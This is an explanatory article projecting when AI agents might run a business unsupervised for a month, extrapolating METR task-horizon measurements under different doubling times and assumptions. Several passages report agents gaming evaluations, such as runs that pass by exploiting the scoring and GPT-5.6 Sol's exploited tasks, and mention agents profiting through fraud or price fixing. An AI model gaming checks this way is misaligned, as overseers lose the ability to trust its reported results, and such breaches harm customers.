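# When could AI agents run businesses unsupervised? Projected dates under different assumptions

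## What does running a business unsupervised for a month mean?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, connected to software that lets it act. The model chooses each step, such as opening a file, running code, sending an email or placing an order. The software, which engineers call a scaffold, provides the tools, returns the results to the model, and repeats the process until the job ends or the budget runs out. An agent with a bank account, a web shop and an inbox has most of the equipment it needs to trade. It is harder to tell whether it could trade competently for a month while the owner is away, and since 2025 people have tried to predict when that will be possible by extending a trend.

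METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can finish, where length means the time a skilled person would take. That length has grown exponentially for years, and extending the trend gives a projected date for when it will reach a month of work. But METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and most of the disagreement over dates is about how well the trend applies to running a business.

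### What a task horizon measures

A task horizon, which METR calls a time horizon, is the length of task, measured in a skilled human's working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons at two success rates. An agent should succeed half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, and 80% of the time on tasks at its 80% horizon, which is shorter. The doubling time is the calendar time a horizon takes to double.

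Task length works as a measure of difficulty for AI agents, even though a long task can be routine and a short one very hard. Longer tasks have more steps where something can go wrong, and according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents tend to have the knowledge for each step but struggle to chain many steps together.

To get the number, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, by rewriting parts of it for a graphics chip, takes eight hours. The longest take up to 30 hours. METR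 has since added more tasks, but the collection still consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

Next, researchers time people doing the tasks. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, by professionals with an average of about five years of experience. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no human timings and estimated the length themselves. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that longer tasks are more likely to have estimated lengths, and these are the tasks that matter for a month of work.

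The agent then attempts each task several times (six, in METR's current procedure), and a program marks each attempt as a success or failure. Human reviewers check suspicious runs for cases where the agent passed by exploiting the marking instead of doing the job, and change the score where necessary.

The last step is to fit a curve. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve, which slopes from near-certain success down to near-certain failure, to the results against the logarithm of human time. Rearranged a little, their equation for the chance of success *p* on a task of length *t* is:

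p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. If *h* is 16 hours and β is 1, a round value for illustration, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a four-hour task, about a 33% chance on a 32-hour task and about a 9% chance on a 167-hour task.

That last length is one work-month, the figure Kwa and colleagues use for a month of full-time human work. The 9% is not very reliable, because METR had no tasks in that part of the curve. Still, it does show that an agent can sometimes finish jobs longer than its horizon, and one with a 16-hour horizon would occasionally complete a month-long job.

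The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can run. METR notes that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A 50% horizon is also an average, so an agent's chance of success can differ widely between tasks of that length. METR's example is GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The difference matters to a business owner because an agent that sometimes fails at bookkeeping can try again, while one that always fails needs replacing.

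The people in METR's comparison also work more slowly than "skilled professional" suggests. They had no prior context for each task, so METR likens them to new hires or freelancers. When Kwa and colleagues tried a small set of tasks from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. At that ratio, work that takes a newcomer 167 hours would take an experienced employee about one to four working days. A work-month on METR's scale may therefore be much less than an experienced shop manager gets done in a month.

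METR defines a long task as one where later work depends on what happened earlier, as when each fix to a complicated program uncovers another fault. It treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up. Running a business involves both kinds of work. Customer emails can mostly be handled separately, but if the agent makes a bad bulk order in the first week, it still has to deal with the unsold stock in the third.

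### What counts as unsupervised, and as success

"Unsupervised" means that no human makes, approves or corrects business decisions during the month. Humans may still do physical work on the agent's instructions, so a courier can restock a shelf when the agent asks. But the month doesn't count as unsupervised if an owner signs off every order above $200, or if a bookkeeper notices that the agent is selling below cost and fixes the prices.

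Anything the owner settles before the month begins, such as the starting capital, line of business and written instructions, does not count as supervision. The owner may watch during the month but not intervene. If the agent asks which supplier to use and gets an answer, the unsupervised month has ended. Another AI agent may act as manager. Signatures are harder to classify. Someone who signs a form only because the law requires a human name is acting much like a courier, but someone who reads it first and might refuse is approving a decision.

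This definition is strict, which makes any projected date much later. Todd argued in a 2025 essay on METR's graph that agents able to do multi-week tasks could probably manage multi-year projects with a little oversight, because people could break the projects into chunks. The same reasoning applies to running a business for a month. If a manager checks and corrects everything each Friday, one 167-hour task becomes four of about 42 hours, which reduces the requirement by two doublings. Many businesses would be happy with that arrangement, and it could be possible well before a month of unsupervised operation.

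As for success, three standards are in play, and claims that an AI "ran a business" often leave it unclear which one applies.

- **Solvency:** the business can still pay its debts as they fall due throughout the month.
- **Profit:** it stays solvent and also takes in more than it spends.
- **Clean profit:** it makes that profit without a serious legal or ethical breach, such as defrauding customers, fixing prices with a competitor or hiding income from the tax office.

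An agent can stay solvent for a month without doing any work if its starting balance covers its costs. For example, an agent that starts with $10,000 and has fixed costs of $50 a day can do nothing for 30 days and finish with $8,500. A solvency result therefore means little unless the starting balance and running costs are reported with it.

Requiring a profit means the business must actually trade, but one month is a short time to judge profitability. A well-run shop can lose money in January, and a single large order can make a badly run one profitable. Whether the business made a profit also depends on which costs are counted. These should clearly include the fees for running the model and the wages of the people doing the physical work, though the wages would be easy to leave out if those people are staff of the company running the trial.

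An owner would presumably want assurance of clean profit before going away, but it is by far the hardest standard to check. An owner can check solvency in seconds by looking at the bank balance. A breach may surface only months later, when a customer complains or an auditor visits, and someone then has to judge how serious it was. The standard is meant to catch profits made in the wrong way, much as METR's reviewers catch good test scores that an agent got in the wrong way.

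It also depends on judgement, where agents seem weaker. METR's November 2026 update added open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports the finding that models still do worse on tasks that call for judgement than on coding. The open-ended tasks concerned AI research, so they are only loosely comparable to running a shop.

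### The projection formula

To turn all this into a date takes one line of arithmetic:

date = starting date + doubling time × number of doublings

The starting date is the day to which the latest usable horizon belongs. The number of doublings is the distance from that horizon to the one the job requires:

number of doublings = log₂(work-month / current 50% horizon) + reliability term + domain term + operating-time term

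The base-2 logarithm is the number of times the current horizon must double to reach a work-month. Each of the other terms is also the logarithm of a factor, so adding the terms multiplies the factors. A consideration that makes the required horizon twice as long adds one doubling, and one that makes it ten times as long adds about 3.3.

The reliability term covers the gap between an agent's 50% horizon and its horizon at the reliability threshold, the success rate it must reach to count as able to do the job. The domain term covers the domain penalty, the factor by which an agent's horizon is shorter on business work than on METR's software tasks. A stricter standard of success can increase this penalty, since an agent may be able to work profitably for longer than it can work cleanly.

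The operating-time term converts task length into how long an agent can keep a business running in calendar time. The term is negative if a month of trading splits into many small independent jobs, because the agent then needs a horizon shorter than a work-month. It is positive if small errors pile up from week to week.

The simplest case sets all three of these terms to zero and assumes a 50% horizon of 16 hours on 7 April 2026 that doubles every 130 days. Reaching 167 hours requires a 10.4-fold increase, or 3.4 doublings, which takes about 440 days. The horizon reaches 32 hours in mid-August 2026, 64 hours just before Christmas and 128 hours at the start of May 2027, then passes 167 hours around 21 June 2027.

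Both inputs are open to dispute. METR has since published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the newest agents at about a work week. The 130-day line passes 40 hours in late September 2026, so a work week in the autumn is roughly on that line, and starting from a later point on the same line gives the same date. A different doubling time would change the date, because it multiplies every term in the formula.

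In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended their own trend and forecast a horizon of more than one work-month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The best agent they had measured, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and their doubling time was 207 days. With those figures and a start in April 2025, the formula gives 6.5 doublings and a date in December 2028, near the early end of their range. The simplest case gives a date a year and a half sooner because it assumes faster doubling and starts from an agent that was already above their trend.

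June 2027 is the projected date for an agent to have an even chance of finishing a self-contained, month-long programming job of the kind METR sets. Projecting a date for running a business also requires assumptions about reliability, domain and operating time. The reference case, a middle set of assumptions, uses 80% reliability, a tenfold domain penalty and one work-month, with the same 130-day doubling time. The tenfold penalty alone adds about 14 months.

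## How long a task can agents do now, and how fast has that grown?

The newest agents can finish tasks about a work week long, according to press accounts of METR's update of 20 November 2026. Faisal includes GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September, and adds that the length of task agents can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In the update's title, Kinniment and colleagues warn that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

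METR added tasks to its collection for the update. Newsroom America reports that some of them would take people far longer than any of the old ones, and that these times are estimates. Timing people on such tasks would be slow and expensive, since one attempt could take a professional weeks.

The best starting point for a projection is still Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. METR estimates its time horizon at "at least 16 hours" at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80%. METR plots models by release date, which for Mythos Preview is 7 April 2026. "About a work week" is too imprecise for a projection because it could mean 35 hours or 50, and neither press account gives an interval, a success rate or the 80% horizon that the reference case depends on.

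Using the newer figure would barely change the simplest case. Starting from a 40-hour horizon for Astra on 3 September, agents would reach a work-month horizon around 29 May 2027, about three weeks earlier than when starting from Mythos Preview. The horizon would have grown 2.5-fold in the 149 days between the two models, doubling every 113 days. That is close to Faisal's 3.6 months, but the match may be partly luck, because one model's horizon is a lower bound and the other's is a round number.

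### The record so far

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces the climb on METR's chart. GPT-4, released in March 2023, could do tasks that take a programmer four minutes. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached three hours in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. (GPT-5's figure rose from two hours and 17 minutes when METR remeasured it on a larger set of tasks.)

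The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 has an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes David Rein of METR as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The interval for Mythos Preview is 8.5 to 55 hours, so the true figure could be below the reported "at least 16."

The projected dates depend heavily on where in this interval the true horizon lies. With a 130-day doubling time, a true horizon of 8.5 hours in April 2026 would move the simplest case from June 2027 to mid-October 2027. A true horizon of 55 hours would move it to the start of November 2026, which has already passed. Both ends of the interval now look unlikely, because the press figure for Astra is one work week, or 40 hours. A horizon of 55 hours in April implies about 120 hours by early September, while 8.5 hours implies only 19. If the press figure is roughly right, 16 hours was a reasonable estimate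 for April.

In June 2026, METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, and got an even less usable result because Sol passed some tasks by exploiting the scoring. Its 50% horizon is 11.3 hours if those runs count as failures, more than 270 hours if they count as successes, and 71 hours if they are handled another way. If the horizon doubles every 130 days, it would reach a work-month in late 2027 starting from 11.3 hours, or in late 2026 starting from 71 hours. At 270 hours, Sol would already be well past a work-month. METR did not treat these numbers as robust, and they are a poor basis for projections because the choice of scoring rule can change the estimate by a factor of 24.

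METR warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models, so the best agent may be one METR hasn't measured. The May 2026 version listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon.

One of two partial checks on METR's numbers is WeirdML, a separate benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. *WeirdML Time Horizons* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 38 hours, with an interval of 22 to 62, compared with METR's 12 hours. It gives GPT-4 24 minutes, compared with METR's four. The two intervals for Opus 4.6 overlap, so the results don't strictly conflict. But the threefold difference equals 1.65 doublings, or about seven months of progress at one doubling every 130 days, even though both sets of tasks are technical and much more like each other than like running a shop.

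The other check doesn't use long tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Among the models METR measured, the 80% horizon has doubled with each rise of about five points, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the most powerful available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours, presumably at 50% success. His estimate agrees well with the work week reported for Astra, but it is limited support because converting index points to hours relies on METR's earlier measurements and assumes that the relationship continues beyond them.

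Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours, slightly above the 3.1 hours used here. Starting from four hours would make any date that depends on the 80% horizon about seven weeks earlier.

### Why measurement fails above 16 hours

When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR has too few long tasks. Lee explains that it needs some tasks a model can do and others it can't, to set lower and upper limits on the model's ability. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little to set an upper limit.

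METR had tried to prevent this problem with Time Horizon 1.1, the version of its measurement introduced in January 2026. It enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). That narrowed the intervals for the models available then. But only five of the 31 long tasks had lengths measured by timing people, and models soon caught up with the rest.

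A rough calculation shows how little evidence separates the longest time horizons. Suppose that all 31 long tasks take 12 hours and that β, the steepness of the success curve, is 1. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would pass about 18 of them, one with a 55-hour horizon about 25, and one with a 270-hour horizon about 30. Only about five tasks therefore separate a horizon of just over one work week from one of nearly seven. A few broken tasks or cases of cheating could easily account for that difference, which is why the scoring of Sol's runs mattered so much.

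The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too, though METR treats the human time for each task as exact. People sometimes fail a task, many tasks have only a few timed attempts, and some have no successful attempt. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the calculation with this uncertainty included, and the intervals around the models' horizons widened by a modest 14%.

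Other changes had larger effects. METR averages only the successful human attempts, which understates the difficulty of tasks that many people fail. Accounting for the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. At a 130-day doubling time, this correction would bring the date for a work-month forward by seven to ten weeks. ErnestScribbler also considered a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people, which could happen if METR's contractors were all unusually quick. Such an error would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, shifting the date by about five months.

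The November update added longer tasks, which was the obvious remedy. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted that her colleagues might struggle to create new software tasks, similar to the old ones, that could measure the agents of late 2026. She pointed out that agents had already built a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns C code into something a computer can run), jobs that would take a person many weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than a naive reading of the agents' horizons would have suggested. Both jobs have extremely clear specifications, which helps an agent a great deal, but they are still a reason to think that a horizon of 12 or 16 hours understates what agents can do on the most clearly specified long projects.

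### How fast the horizon has doubled

To estimate a doubling time, researchers plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line:

log₂(horizon) = a + date / doubling time

Here *a* sets the height of the line, and the doubling time sets its slope. If the points follow a straight line on this scale, growth is exponential. METR also fitted other curves to data from models released between 2019 and early 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line in ordinary hours or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. A logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling, fitted poorly because METR saw no sign of slowing. The early part of a logistic curve also looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data would lead to very different ceilings.

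The estimated doubling time depends mostly on which models go into the fit. METR gets 196 days using all models since 2019, 131 days using those from 2023 onward, and 89 days using those from 2024 onward. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) get 129 days from 2023 onward in *The Customer Is the Builder*, an economics paper on whether companies will write their own software instead of buying it. The table shows the simplest case recalculated with each estimate in place of the 130 days.

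| Doubling time | Data behind it | Source | Work-month reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Models since 2024, 228 tasks | METR | Early February 2027 |
| 109 days | Models since 2024, older 170 tasks | METR | Mid-April 2027 |
| About 3.6 months | METR's November 2026 update | Faisal | Mid-April 2027 |
| About 4 months | METR's chart before the update | Newsroom America | Late May 2027 |
| 129 days | Models since 2023 | Malo and colleagues | Mid-June 2027 |
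| 131 days | Models since 2023, 228 tasks | METR | Late June 2027 |
| About 5 months | June 2023 to February 2026, WeirdML tasks | *WeirdML Time Horizons* | Early September 2027 |
| 196 days | Models since 2019 | METR | Late January 2028 |

The fits to data since 2019 and since 2024 give final dates almost exactly a year apart, and each has a weakness. The 2019 fit includes several years in which horizons grew more slowly, including the period of GPT-2, which could barely do anything METR would call a task. The 2024 fit includes far fewer models, so its slope depends heavily on the last two or three, which have the widest uncertainty intervals. When Lee wrote in April 2026, Opus 4.6 had just doubled the horizon of GPT-5.2, which was only two months older. He concluded that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

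The 89-day doubling time depends partly on the choice of tasks. The older collection of tasks gives 109 days for models since 2024, so changing the tasks alone moved the estimate by about a fifth. METR also published the 89-day figure before March 2026, when it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which makes the trend less steep, so an updated fit of the same models would probably give a doubling time longer than 89 days.

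However, ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, even when the horizons changed a lot. This is because if every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles but the doubling time stays the same. For a projection of 3.4 doublings at 130 days each, a 10% error in the doubling time would shift the projected date by about six weeks.

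That result covers errors in human times, but not the choice of tasks or models, which matters more. ErnestScribbler also notes that the public data can't rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks would be shorter than an ordinary professional would need. Growth at the top of the scale would then be faster than METR's figures show, with a shorter doubling time.

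A doubling time of 130 days seems a fair middle value. It is based on enough models to avoid depending on the last few, and it leaves out the slow early years. The more recent estimates from METR's chart are slightly shorter, at 3.6 to 4 months, and the WeirdML estimate is about three weeks longer. Using 130 days for the future assumes that the pace holds, which a fit to past models can't establish.

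### Published dates for a work-month

In 2025, METR forecast that agents would be able to do tasks that take a person a month of work between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Extending its trend from o3 gives a task length of six hours in April 2026 and ten hours in early September. The corresponding figures are 16 hours for Mythos Preview and about 40 hours for Astra, so after less than a year and a half the projection was too low by a factor of about four.

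In newer projections published in October 2026, Malo and colleagues project that agents will reach a work-month at 50% success in September 2027 on a faster trend or November 2028 on a slower one. At 80% success, the dates are September 2028 and August 2030. The gap between the two trends widens from 14 months to 23 because the higher success rate requires more doublings, and each doubling takes longer on the slower trend. They write about software purchasing and describe the projections as an extrapolation of benchmark results, not a forecast of what customers will do.

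Malo and colleagues' September 2027 date is three months later than the simplest case in the table, even though both use practically the same doubling time. This is because they extend a fitted line, while the simplest case starts from the best measured model, Mythos Preview. A line that doubles every 129 days and reaches 167 hours in mid-September 2027 would have been at about ten hours on 7 April 2026, when Mythos Preview was at 16. Mythos Preview was therefore about 0.7 doublings above the line, or 90 days at 129 days per doubling.

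If Mythos Preview scored 16 hours partly by luck, a projection that starts from that score will give dates that are too early. This is a real risk when the starting model has the highest score, since the top result in any noisy set is more likely to be too high than too low. A fitted line smooths out lucky and unlucky measurements, but if growth has been speeding up, a line fitted to several years of data will run below the newest models and predict dates that are too late.

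So far, the second error has been larger. Malo and colleagues tested their approach by fitting a trend to older models and comparing it with later ones, which exceeded the trend by a median factor of 3.6. That is 1.85 doublings, or eight months of growth at a 130-day doubling time and a year at 196 days. The line implied by Malo and colleagues' September 2027 date reaches about 22 hours in early September 2026, and the reported figure for Astra is also above it, at nearly twice that length. Two models in a row above the line are harder to attribute to luck than one.

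The back-test supports starting projections from a recent model, which avoids carrying an old shortfall forward. It doesn't justify moving every projection a year earlier, because it covers only one period, in which growth sped up, and its models are not independent trials, since each builds on the methods of the ones before. A line fitted just before a slowdown would have overestimated later growth. At 80% success, starting from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours gives late April 2028, compared with September 2028 on the faster trend of Malo and colleagues.

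### Does human time track difficulty evenly?

All these dates rest on the assumption that each doubling is an equal advance, so that going from four minutes to eight is about as large a step as going from 80 hours to 160. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 models.

METR's success curve can be written as a straight line in the logarithm of human time, where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the length of the task:

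log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The value of α is higher for more capable agents, and β is again the steepness. Each doubling of *t* lowers the left-hand side by the same amount, whether the task takes two minutes or two days. Nguyen and Fithian, who are statisticians at Berkeley, replaced the straight line with a flexible curve *f*:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

The curve converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI, and the same curve applies to every agent. It can't go down as tasks get longer, but it can rise steeply in some places and hardly at all in others. In a fuller version of the model, a task can also be harder or easier than its length suggests, and related tasks can be unusually hard or easy together. Each model was repeatedly fitted to four-fifths of the data and scored on its predictions for the remaining fifth. The flexible versions predicted better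 overall.

The fitted curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a task that takes a person half an hour is only slightly harder for an AI than one that takes two or three minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian say explicitly that they are not challenging the exponential growth, though a critic might call some of it an illusion because models crossed the easy stretch without improving much. The easy stretch doesn't seem to explain the acceleration, because the horizon grew faster after models had left it. On the figures that Lee lists, the horizon went from GPT-4's four minutes to o1's 40 in 21 months, doubling roughly every six months. That period contains most of the easy stretch, where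 progress should have looked unusually fast. The horizon then doubled roughly every four months from o1 to GPT-5, and every three from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6. If the conversion curve is right, growth in the models' underlying ability sped up even more than the chart suggests.

The criticism is stronger for the range a projection has to cross, from 16 to 167 hours. METR's January collection had very few tasks in that range, so it gave almost no evidence of the curve's shape there. The curve could have another flat stretch. Someone who can organize a week of programming may not need many new skills to organize a month of it, in which case the horizon could jump very quickly from one to the other. Agents that already manage a compiler or a browser are some evidence for this. The curve could also get steeper, for instance if an early design mistake in a month-long project does damage that an agent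 can't notice until the third week. That would hold the horizon back for a while even if the models kept improving at the same rate.

Either possibility would change the projected date even if the pace of AI research stayed the same. METR's new, longer tasks are the first chance to find out which is closer to the truth, provided that the estimates of how long they take people are accurate enough. An error of a factor of two in those estimates would by itself shift the date by more than four months.

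## Will the pace of growth hold?

The dates so far are based on a constant doubling time of 130 days. Doublings could get shorter, for example if better AI speeds up AI research. They could also get longer if developers run short of computing power or easy improvements.

### Three shapes of growth

Suppose the first doubling takes *D* days and each later one takes a fraction *a* less time than the one before. The second takes D × (1 − a), the third D × (1 − a)², and the first *n* together take:

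time for n doublings = D × (1 − (1 − a)^n) / a

If *a* is negative, each doubling takes longer than the last. As *a* approaches zero, the formula reduces to D × n, the constant case used up to now. With a first doubling of 130 days and a change of 10% per doubling, the three shapes give these times, counted from April 2026:

| Doublings needed | Each 10% shorter | Constant | Each 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
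| 3.4 (the simplest case) | 13 months | 14 months | 16 months |
| 9 (roughly the reference case) | 26 months | 38 months | 58 months |
| 12 (the reference case with eight work-months instead of one) | 31 months | 51 months | 91 months |

For the simplest case, it hardly matters whether growth speeds up or slows down. The date moves from June 2027 to early May or mid-August, a shift smaller than the uncertainty in the starting point. For nine doublings, the earliest and latest dates are more than two and a half years apart. The second doubling differs from the first by only 13 days, but the changes compound, and the ninth takes 56 days if growth speeds up and 279 if it slows down. The total effect grows roughly with the square of the number of doublings. If each doubling took 20% more or less time than the one before, nine doublings could take anywhere from 19 to 89 months.

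If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, all the doublings together take no more than D / a, or 1,300 days, so the horizon would become infinite in late October 2029. If doublings lengthen instead, the horizon stays finite and keeps growing, but more slowly than an exponential.

A model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid AI progress, is similarly sensitive. It has a parameter that plays much the same role as 1 − a. A value of 1 means purely exponential growth, and a lower value means that each doubling is easier than the last. Thomas Kwa, first author on METR's 2025 paper, has pointed out that changing this parameter alone can move the model's date for an "automated coder", an AI able to take over an AI company's programming, between 2028 and 2050. There is little data for choosing its value.

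One of the modellers replied that the range is even wider, because the model also allows doublings to get harder, which can make the date arbitrarily late. With that modeller's other settings, purely exponential growth gives 2035. The modeller put little weight on that date because it also depends on how long a horizon an automated coder needs, which people disagree about a lot. The reply largely concedes Kwa's point. Like an automated coder, an agent that can run a business is many doublings away.

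### Evidence that growth is speeding up

The most direct evidence comes from one company, Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small METR team examined the company's benchmark scores for unreleased models, its figures on headcount and the computing power used to train models, and its staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

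Much of the public case rests on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In its overall judgement, METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

The estimated speed-up depends on the analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of handling the benchmarks give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other developers lowers the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less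 than its competitors do. The first explanation would make 1.4 the better estimate for the industry.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for most of it, perhaps 80%, mainly by assisting human researchers, and that other factors played a large part in late 2025. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos model, quotes a report from Anthropic that fits a large role for other factors. Anthropic said it had interviewed the people involved in one research advance and confirmed that they got no significant help from the AI models of the time.

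Employees describe a much larger effect. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If the company is moving only twice as fast, either those self-ratings are far too high or some other limit, such as waiting for experiments to finish, keeps most of the extra output from speeding up the company.

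Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, that included most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.) ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show competitors how to go faster too. METR says that readers have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

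There are some reasons to trust that judgement. METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it did get free use of Anthropic's models for the work. The finding also went against expectations. According to the AI newsletter thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

If task horizons sped up as much as AECI scores, an earlier doubling time of 130 days would fall to 93 days with a speed-up of 1.4, or 68 days with a speed-up of 1.9. METR's results for public models offer a rough test. Starting from Mythos Preview's 16 hours in April 2026, the horizon in early September would be 35 hours with a 130-day doubling time, 49 with 93 days and 72 with 68 days. Press reports put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a work week, which fits the first two estimates but looks too low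 for the third. However, Astra is an OpenAI model, and the AECI estimate includes models available only inside Anthropic, so the full speed-up may not have reached the public yet.

A single increase in pace also doesn't mean that growth will keep accelerating. If Anthropic moved from one constant pace to a faster one in October 2025, the projection should use a smaller *D* and keep *a* at zero. Doubling times keep shrinking only if each new model speeds up research by more than the increasing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, data or compute over the next 12 months, and regards further acceleration as a serious risk. It also says its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

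If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, starting at 130 days, the pace of growth doubles in about 21 months. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's pace doubled in roughly a year. If it kept accelerating at that rate, the dates in the table's "10% shorter" column would probably be too late.

A separate argument that doubling times will shorten starts from the definition of a horizon. An agent that could do tasks of any length would have no finite 50% horizon. If AI ever reaches that level, the horizon must go to infinity at some date. Ordinary exponential growth never does that, so doubling times must get shorter at some point. Kwa considers this a good argument. Todd gives a practical version in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*: once AI has learned the general planning and error correction needed for tasks of several weeks, it should be able to manage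 tasks of several months too.

That argument strongly supports the end point but gives almost no indication of timing. The bend could come at a horizon of 50 hours or 50 years. METR's data up to early 2025 fitted a plain exponential well and showed no sign of it. Todd's version is more useful because it places the change near the range a projection has to cross. But it assumes that long tasks need the same skills as shorter ones, just for longer. A month in business also involves learning from customers, whose reactions may take weeks to appear.

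The acceleration may also be weaker outside the tasks that benchmarks cover. METR lists AECI's focus on tasks with checkable answers as one reason it might be overestimating the speed-up. Naam uses OpenAI's data on its internal work to argue that the 80% horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If the same is true of business work, an agent's horizon there will fall further behind its horizon on software tests as growth on those tests accelerates.

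### Reasons to expect slower growth

AI developers' compute purchases have been growing exponentially, which can't continue forever. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) worked out how slower compute growth would affect task horizons.

In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, since a better algorithm gets more out of the same chips. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. Training compute and experimental compute both grow in step with the total, so the model reduces to:

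growth rate of horizon = c × growth rate of total research compute

The constant *c* comes from past data. If compute grows half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast, and its doubling time doubles. When developers buy compute more slowly, the horizon grows more slowly for two reasons: they train smaller models than they otherwise would, and they find fewer improvements to the algorithms.

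To test part of this, Whitfill and colleagues used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share nearly the same algorithms and differ mainly in compute. If the theory is right, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope in both families. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between models and benchmarks. The line flattened somewhat at the top, which would mean diminishing returns, although correcting for how efficiently the models had been trained improved the fit. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive.

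They then used OpenAI's own projections of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. On those projections, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80% success arrives seven years later than on the simple trend. The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon is further from one month, so more of its doublings fall in the slow period.

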